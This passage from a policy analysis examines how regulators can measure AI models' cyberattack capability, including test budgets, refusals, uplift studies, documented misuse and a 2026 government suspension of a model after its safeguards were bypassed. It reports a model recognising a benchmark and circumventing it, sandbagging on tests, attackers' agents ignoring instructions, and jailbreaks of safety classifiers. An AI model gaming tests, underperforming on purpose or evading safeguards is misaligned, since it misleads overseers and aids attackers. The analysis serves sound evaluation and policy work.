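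The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI's estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget, so it probably understates the recent pace. A regulator that keeps the same token limit every year to keep comparisons fair would underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

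### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose that a model fails all of 50 attempts to write an exploit. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%, or about 6%.

An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

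1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.05² ≈ 99.8%.

The model's true success rate may be zero, but 50 failures can't rule out a rate high enough that a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed. The table shows how slowly the upper bound on the success rate falls with further failures. The last column assumes $10 per attempt, which was AISI's average cost with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success rate | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate | Cost of the test |
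|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% | $500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | $1,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6% | $50,000 |

These are the costs for a single task. Few testers would pay $50,000 to show that a model can't exploit one particular flaw.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. A model may make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model always succeeds against 6% of companies and never against the rest. An attacker who uses it 100 times against the same randomly chosen company has only a 6% chance of getting in. But a ransomware gang willing to attack any company can try 100 different ones, and its chance of getting into at least one is then about 99.8%, as it would be if attempts were independent.

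The target may also change after a failure. Wei and colleagues call an environment "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. They assume that an attacker gets only one attempt in such an environment. But an attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own computer after each failure, without anyone else noticing. In many attacks, the attacker perfects an exploit in private and then uses it once against the real target.

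Attackers who learn from failed attempts can also succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent. Qwen did so by rewriting its instructions after each attempt, and a human attacker could read the failed attempts too.

More basically, the bound allows only for bad luck with one setup. If an agent's software can't communicate properly with the target, the agent could fail 5,000 times without showing anything about what the model would do with better software. Testers therefore usually learn more from varying the setup than from repeating it, at least until they find one that works reasonably well.

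### Refusals and substitute models

A model that declines a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it, unless the testers distinguish refusal from inability. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when outside organizations tested Claude Fable 5 in the short time before a US order took it offline. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but separate programs called classifiers screen Fable 5's work for sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity. When the classifiers flagged something, Anthropic's own apps passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers who connected through the programming interface got a refusal, unless they had chosen the older model as a fallback.

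Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 and instead tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Fable 5's classifiers had flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, after an average of 27 turns. In a test of exploiting known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anyone who tested Fable 5, the public product, and let it fall back to Opus 4.8 would have measured a rate close to 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, so the size of the error depends heavily on the test.

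The substitution wasn't always easy to see, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding software recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Testers also disagreed about how to score it. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, included the older model's answers, which affected about 8% of tasks in its main index. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports results with the fallback on, because refusals were so common on biology and cybersecurity questions. According to DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI also calculated scores that counted refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this cut Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

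Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the problem returned with the next version. On a test called SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with their help and 10.69% (28 tasks) if the tasks they helped with counted as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks that it handled alone, or 42%. That figure may overstate the model's ability, because the tasks that did not trigger the classifiers may have been easier, but 10.69% is clearly too low.

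Refusals can also hide progress. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when safeguards were off, but about the same when they were on. A developer can also change the safeguards at any time. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to do some vulnerability discovery that it had blocked in Fable 5, so scores on those tasks could rise without any change in skill.

A regulator who wants to know what a model could do if someone stole its weights or got past its classifiers needs a score from tests run without those classifiers. DeepLearning.AI objects that such a score describes a version the public can't use. That objection is right for a customer choosing a product.

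### Models that recognize a test

A model might also hold back because it has recognized a test. Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best.

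Hacking tests are probably among the easier tests for a model to recognize. A capture-the-flag puzzle asks for a flag, and a simulated company with no employees looks unrealistic.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test, but not whether they act on that recognition. A model that does could score too low by deliberately underperforming, often called sandbagging, or too high by cheating. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around the test instead of doing the research.

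Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which such thoughts had little effect, and a third which found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This research is mostly about whether models behave well rather than how well they can hack, and a model that behaves better during a test could still try its hardest at the hacking tasks.

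Sandbagging on cyber tests is a reasonable worry, but there is little direct evidence of it so far. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did, but that automated monitoring during internal use found no sandbagging. It reported the same for Claude Opus 5. Such monitoring can miss a model that underperforms without writing anything suspicious. There is much stronger evidence that weak scaffolds and small budgets lower scores, so a regulator with limited money should probably address those first.

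Testers have some ways to check whether a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. They can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did by using its own real code in some tests of behavior. With access to the weights, they can also alter the internal signals that seem to represent being tested and see whether the results change. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then used this method to make it behave as it did with real users. Outside testers who can only send prompts can't alter these signals.

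### Building an upper estimate

Developers and governments still have to make decisions, and testers can help by deliberately estimating capability on the high side. They can test a version of the model without refusals, fine-tune it for the task, publish the testing budget and add a safety margin. This gives an estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve, but not a proven upper bound, because nobody can try every setup.

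Testing without refusals takes little extra computing if the refusals come from separate filters, which the developer can switch off. Refusals that the model learned in training are harder to remove. Developers can train a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 when it tried to break its own safeguards. The main drawback is that someone then has to guard a copy of the model with no restraints. Outside testers also depend on the developer to supply this version, and it may not have exactly the same skills as the original.

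Fine-tuning also needs little computing power, as CyberFactory showed. Preparing practice tasks and correct solutions takes more effort and requires skill. If a model is deliberately underperforming, training it on correct solutions should reduce the problem, but only on tasks for which testers have those solutions. The score after training may be too high if the training taught the model something new, or too low if an attacker has better examples. Results for one version also may not hold for later ones, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

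Testers can publish their budget at almost no cost, but running more attempts adds expense. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. That is small next to the cost of training, but it excludes staff and the cost of building the tasks. Testers can also report Irregular's measure, cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that fails 50 times at $10 per attempt could still have a success rate of 5.8%, and an attacker would then pay about $170 per success. A reader who sees both the score and the budget can judge whether a criminal group could afford to spend more.

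*The Evaluation Differential* argues that auditors should report restricted claims instead of a bare capability score. For example, testers could report that a model didn't complete a certain attack in 50 attempts of 50 million tokens each, even though it was fine-tuned and didn't refuse. They would make no claim about attackers with ten times the budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. This may be difficult because the scores of all ten models in AISI's cyber tests were still rising when the tokens ran out.

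The safety margin has to cover what the tests left out. Suppose a rule applies to models that score 40% or more, and a new model scores 30% with 50 million tokens per attempt. At 5.4 points per doubling of tokens, an attacker who used four times as many would gain about 11 points and reach 41%. An 11-point margin would therefore bring the model under the rule. It would also bring in every other model that scores 29% or more, including some that would never reach 40% with any number of tokens, and their developers would face precautions or delays.

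Past results give only a rough idea of how large the margin should be. A margin of 11 points would cover a fourfold increase in tokens in this example, but Project Zero's changes to the agent raised one CyberSecEval 2 score by 95 points. A 95-point margin would be unusable because every model would fail the test.

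## Telling offensive from defensive capability

As Feldgoise and Dohmen warned, the wording of the 2024 draft rule for cloud companies covered almost any model that can write code. The overlap between offensive and defensive skills is hard to avoid, because nobody can fix insecure code without recognizing what makes it insecure. A developer could try to train this skill out of a model, but the model would then be worse at coding and put more flaws into new software.

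### One flaw, two users

Suppose thousands of websites use the same small program to read images that visitors upload. Each image file includes a width, and the program sets aside memory based on that number without checking that it is correct.

A defender asks a model to review a program that reads images. The model finds that the program doesn't check an image's stated width, then makes an image with a false width and confirms that it crashes the program. The defender then asks whether an outsider could do anything worse than cause a crash, because the program's maintainers have other bugs to fix and need to know how urgent this one is. An attacker would ask the same questions in the same order, perhaps in the same words.

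A defender and an attacker do the same work until they know how serious the flaw is. The defender then asks the model for a few lines of code that check an image's width, tests them and releases an update. The attacker asks for an image that takes control of the server, looks for websites that use the program and tries to get in unnoticed. CyberGym, the benchmark in which models trigger known flaws, stops before this point, so it measures a skill that both need.

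Some defenders also need working exploits. Penetration testers, for example, use them to break into their clients' systems and then report how they did it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to secure important software, gives an example from wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library, since patched, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

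Attackers can in turn compare the old code with the patched version to find the flaw, which still exposes anyone who hasn't installed the update. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into exploits this way. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google has discovered an AI framework designed to do the same.

Lawmakers could narrow the definition by listing tasks that only attackers need, by asking how much a model adds to what existing tools can do, or by looking at who uses the model and with what permission.

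### Tasks that only attackers need

Anthropic uses a list of tasks in four categories to decide what its classifiers should block. It published the list when it brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, evading security software, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
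| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware, installing updates | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that it thinks help attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly do some of them, such as evading detection, but considers the potential harm too great.

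The categories work well for extreme cases, such as a request for ransomware, but several ordinary requests do not fit clearly into one. The request "find the bugs in this code" could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether other models could find the same bugs. Neither the user nor the classifier can determine that until the model has done the work.

A single task can involve work from more than one category in Anthropic's scheme. Fixing a known flaw is benign, but programmers often add a test that triggers the old flaw to make sure it doesn't come back. Such a test may be the first half of an exploit, and exploit development is high-risk. Studying malware is also benign, but an analyst may have a damaged sample that needs repair before it will run, and Anthropic prohibits debugging malware. A company may want a realistic phishing email for staff training. Security training is benign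 and phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, while social engineering with no malware or other cyber element is outside the scheme, although it was on the Commerce Department's 2024 list.

Anthropic says that whether a high-risk request is offensive or defensive depends on context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier with access only to the conversation often can't determine either.

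Evidence from real misuse gives some support to using a list of prohibited tasks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware and 84% to evade defenses, both prohibited tasks. But the most dangerous users did these two tasks about as often as the least dangerous ones. Lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network, best distinguished the most dangerous users. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, and their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

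Lateral movement is in the high-risk dual-use category because penetration testers do it too. Anthropic designed the risk score, so the link between lateral movement and high scores may partly reflect that design if the score gives extra weight to such techniques. Still, a law that listed only tasks unique to attackers would omit lateral movement, the task that best identified dangerous users in this sample.

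A list of prohibited tasks is also more useful for sorting requests than for sorting models. A backdoor and a remote-support program differ mainly in whether the computer's owner agreed to it. A model that can write remote-support software can probably write a backdoor, so a test for prohibited skills would flag most good coding models. Testing only for evasion would be narrower but could miss a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tests, yet only Astra could take over AISI's Zero Energy network.

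### Uplift and its moving baseline

A definition based on uplift needs a baseline for comparison. Let B(t) be everything else that the attacker can get at time t, and let p be the attacker's chance of success. The uplift from model m is then

U(m, t) = p(m and B(t)) − p(B(t)).

This excludes a model that can only do what a free scanner already does. In 2024, NTIA's *Public Safety* called the added cyber risk from open-weight models "unclear" and noted that people could already get attack tools such as Metasploit for free.

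B(t) includes other AI models, so a model's uplift can fall as they improve. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools and 60% with a new model, an uplift of 50 percentage points. A year later, someone releases a free model that gives the attacker a 55% chance of success. The older model's uplift is now 5 points, so it would no longer meet a definition that requires 20, although its weights are the same and potential victims are no safer.

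Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library, to illustrate how a model's usefulness to attackers depends on what other tools can already do. A model that could find Log4Shell would have given attackers a large advantage in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would give them none today because every scanner detects it.

A threshold based on uplift can also miss the combined effect of several small releases. If ten developers, one after another, release models that each add 5 points to the attacker's chance of success, that chance rises from 10% to 60%, but no model comes near the 20-point threshold. A law could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a set date or by leaving AI models out of it. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for information available elsewhere seems to take the second approach. But with a fixed baseline, the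 definition would eventually cover models that add nothing to what attackers can already do.

The choice of baseline was central to the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. The US government restricted the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find several vulnerabilities and produce code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also said on the day of the order that other public models found the flaws without any bypass.

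If these tests were sound, Fable 5 gave an attacker no uplift on those flaws. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and tests on a few easy flaws don't show how much the model could help an attacker with harder ones. In the Firefox test described earlier, the same underlying model, running as Mythos 5, produced full exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The model's measured uplift over Opus 4.8 can therefore be zero or about 80 points, depending on the task.

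Experts outside the company dispute the baseline too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Later scores for Mythos 5 may partly reconcile the two views, since its lead over Opus 4.8 was small on CyberGym but far larger when the models had to write exploits.

### People with and without a model

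Comparing two models leaves out the person using them. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the same task to people with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the RAND experiment mentioned earlier, which AISI commissioned and which used this method. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then asked everyone to attempt three complete attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

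Most of these effects were statistically insignificant, but that does not show that AI made no difference. If each group had contained 40 novices, the margin of error could have been about 22 points, and an 18-point difference would be consistent with anything from no benefit to a 40-point gain. AI helped novices most with the opening steps, which suggests that it mainly helped them get started. Refusals may have reduced the effect, since half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused.

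Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, found a much larger effect. They paired 40 people, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated network. People with AI made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, and the person with AI made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

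The two studies' results may differ because Yu and colleagues used a newer model as an agent, while the RAND participants had chatbots, and because counting findings captures partial progress that a count of completed attacks misses. People still mattered, since the same AI working alone made 22 findings but never reached the internal network, and the highest individual score in the study went to someone without AI.

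It is unsettled who benefits most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as teams without it. Among elite teams, the figure was up to 4.1 times, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. This is the opposite of the RAND pattern, but the organizers didn't assign AI at random, so the elite teams that used it may have been better prepared anyway.

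Newer agents may make the user's skill less important. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 in total to have Claude Code solve the RAND challenges, and the human mainly dealt with frozen processes. For a novice who could solve none of the challenges alone, the uplift is close to the model's whole ability.

Yu and colleagues studied a defensive profession but measured success largely by how far people broke into a network. An uplift study that uses such a task can't separate attackers' gains from defenders'. For legal purposes, the study would also have to specify the task, the users' skill and the tools in the comparison group. Otherwise a developer could choose whichever combination gave the smallest effect.

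### Users and permission

A penetration tester and a criminal may run the same commands, but only the tester has the system owner's permission. Developers use this difference to control access. Anthropic lets security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which removes certain safeguards for legitimate work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists restricting some products to vetted organizations as one possible response to dual-use risks.

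Permission is probably the best guide to whether a particular use is harmful. But a test before release can't measure permission, because it isn't a property of the model. Lawmakers can use permission to decide who may use a powerful model, but they need another way to decide which models are powerful enough to restrict. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer check whether users have permission.

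Vetting is also difficult with closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies involved. If so, that person had a real record of helping victims with their security. A hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. Two operators in another group were computing undergraduates in China, one of whom had interned at a security company.

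Honest users can exceed their permission too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 people with AI tested machines outside the agreed scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with AI made 505 such attempts, most of them by four people, and the other group made 8. A criminal's agents can be just as hard to control. In a September 2026 campaign against the print-management program PaperCut, the agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter.

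### Models used in real attacks

Documented misuse has grown more autonomous since 2025. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an early case in which criminals used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which people chose the targets and Claude carried out most of the work. Guru and colleagues gave the campaign's operator the maximum risk score of 100, even though dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques. The difference was the scaffold, which let the model carry out many steps of an attack in sequence.

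Across the 832 banned accounts, the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

By 2026, some groups had automated work that once needed specialists. A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A group that included Chinese undergraduates ran continuous searches for flaws in network equipment, and one search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

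In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker's agents broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting work on an exploit. SC Media reports that they compromised at least 440 servers, with 395 named victim organizations, but gained full control of the internal network at only 12 of them. GreyNoise, the security company that investigated the campaign, found that ordinary security measures helped.

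None of these attackers appears to have used the most capable models. Anthropic found Haiku, Sonnet and Opus used in its cyber cases, but found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Ezra and Zhang say the PaperCut attacker used a cheap open-weight model. The security team Unit 42 found another attacker running an agent mainly on DeepSeek, with exploit code downloaded from the internet. A definition that covered only models at least as skilled as Mythos would have missed all the models these attackers used.

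Such a definition can still be useful, since strict safeguards and limited access may be why attackers haven't used Mythos. Companies also know only about the misuse they detect. The security company Sophos (2026) finds limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. Most of the documented uplift so far is in speed and scale, which a definition based on novel abilities would miss.

### Patching and the balance between sides

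One argument that such models help attackers more than defenders overall is that organizations are slow to install fixes. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier. They had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so defenders were already falling behind. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports Verizon's claim that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

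Suppose attackers and defenders both start work on the day a flaw becomes public. If an exploit takes 30 days to build, an organization that patches after 43 days is exposed for 13 days. If the exploit takes four hours, the organization is exposed for almost 43 days. Even faster exploit development could then add at most four hours of exposure, while patching twice as fast would remove about 21 days.

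Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attempt may do them little harm. A hospital, by contrast, can't install an AI-written fix that might stop its equipment from working. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest for organizations with little money or security staff, which would face AI-assisted attackers while still relying on people for defense.

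The strongest evidence that AI helps defenders comes from organizations that can fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Companies using Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a US government contest in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that organizers had planted in a large body of code and patched 61%. The report adds that attackers usually need several steps to succeed, and defenders can detect them at any step.

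*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests between attacking and defending AI agents. In 23 of them, defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). When defenders also had to keep services running or prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Both papers present this as near-parity, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a sizable advantage for either side. The defenders also had the same AI as the attackers and were ready when the contest began, which is rarely true of a school or a small hospital.

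Project Glasswing shows how finding flaws can outpace fixing them. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 had been patched. The standard 90 days for fixing them had not yet passed, but some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The share fixed was still low in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records. Of 26,153 findings, one record listed 202 as fixed and another listed 421, less than 2% in either case.

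Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data. The percentage exaggerates the danger because nobody has checked most of the findings, and some will be minor or wrong. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. An unpublished finding also doesn't help attackers by itself. But maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, so other people find the same flaws, and an attacker with a similar model might too.

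*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue in which they arrive, wait for a patch and attract more attackers the longer they remain open. In its example, AI strengthens attackers and defenders by the same factor, and defenders keep up only if they improve both discovery and patching. A project that finds 100 flaws a month but can patch only 20 adds 80 to its backlog every month, and finding 200 would not get more of them patched.

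A broad legal definition is easier to justify if attackers gain more from a model than defenders do, because delaying a harmless model does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. If defenders gain more, the same definition does harm when it keeps the model from people who would use it to fix software. The same model can help defenders more in some settings and attackers more in others. Mozilla writes Firefox and can send updates directly to its users, while a school depends on another company's print software and may have nobody to install the fix. The balance would also change if schools patched faster, even with the same model.

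A law that required officials to show that a model helps attackers more than defenders would be very hard to apply. A more workable approach would be to define the skill itself, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, and to consider defenders' needs when deciding who gets access.

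## Whether safeguards should count

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% with its safeguards off, and Opus 4.8, which takes over Fable 5's cyber work, scored 8.8%. Anthropic rates Fable 5's cyber performance as similar to Opus 4.8's. A law that covered every model scoring above 40% on this test would cover Mythos 5. It would cover Fable 5 only if officials judged the underlying model, or if they judged the product with its safeguards on and those safeguards failed.

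The US government faced this choice in June 2026 with no rule to follow, and it took both models off the market for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of June 2026

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Anthropic told the government about the release several times and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval. The legal value of such approval was unclear, because Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier, had set up only voluntary early access.

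Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards for a wide range of blocked tasks.

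However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, citing Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5. Both accounts can be true if AISI's technique worked on only some kinds of request.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Jassy also said that the cyber capabilities of every leading model worried him, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

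Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a company source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down both models and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

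### The dispute over the bypass

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to pull the model. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

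The complaint that Anthropic knew about the risk is weak on its own. Anthropic said openly at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and if that is right, any developer that releases a model accepts some risk of a jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing special, since weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one exploit. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within the margin, and serious if it unlocks dangerous tasks. It says that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within the margin.

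The comparison with weaker models covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. To find out what else the technique could have unlocked, someone would have to try it on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic describes the technique as narrow, but neither side seems to have published results from such a test.

An administration official told Axios that the administration had singled out Anthropic because other models did not surpass Mythos's level and so were not national security threats. Any model at or above that level, the official said, would have to go through the administration. This could explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April. On this view, how much a bypass matters depends on how capable the model is.

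That principle is sensible, but it means the government judged the underlying model first and considered the safeguards only as a possible mitigating factor. The treatment of Mythos 5 fits this reading. Its main protection was its short list of users, and a way around Fable 5's classifiers did not affect that list.

Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that many of the signatories wanted the models back for their own work,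 though people who do that work are also well placed to recognize routine output.

The government had some support. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose the kind of foreseeable risk that would justify intervention in other technologies. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis writes that the order might either reflect a legitimate concern or be disproportionate.

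Some critics suspected another motive, because the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the order, CyberScoop reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). A US official likewise said the government ran its own tests once it saw the issue needed attention, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If officials tested Amazon's technique before they sent the letter, they had about a day to do so.

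### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

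- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground covers certain countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities provides a factual basis for the fear of military-intelligence use. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

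There is also some doubt about what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers whether it was the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, who might include the people needed to fix the problem.

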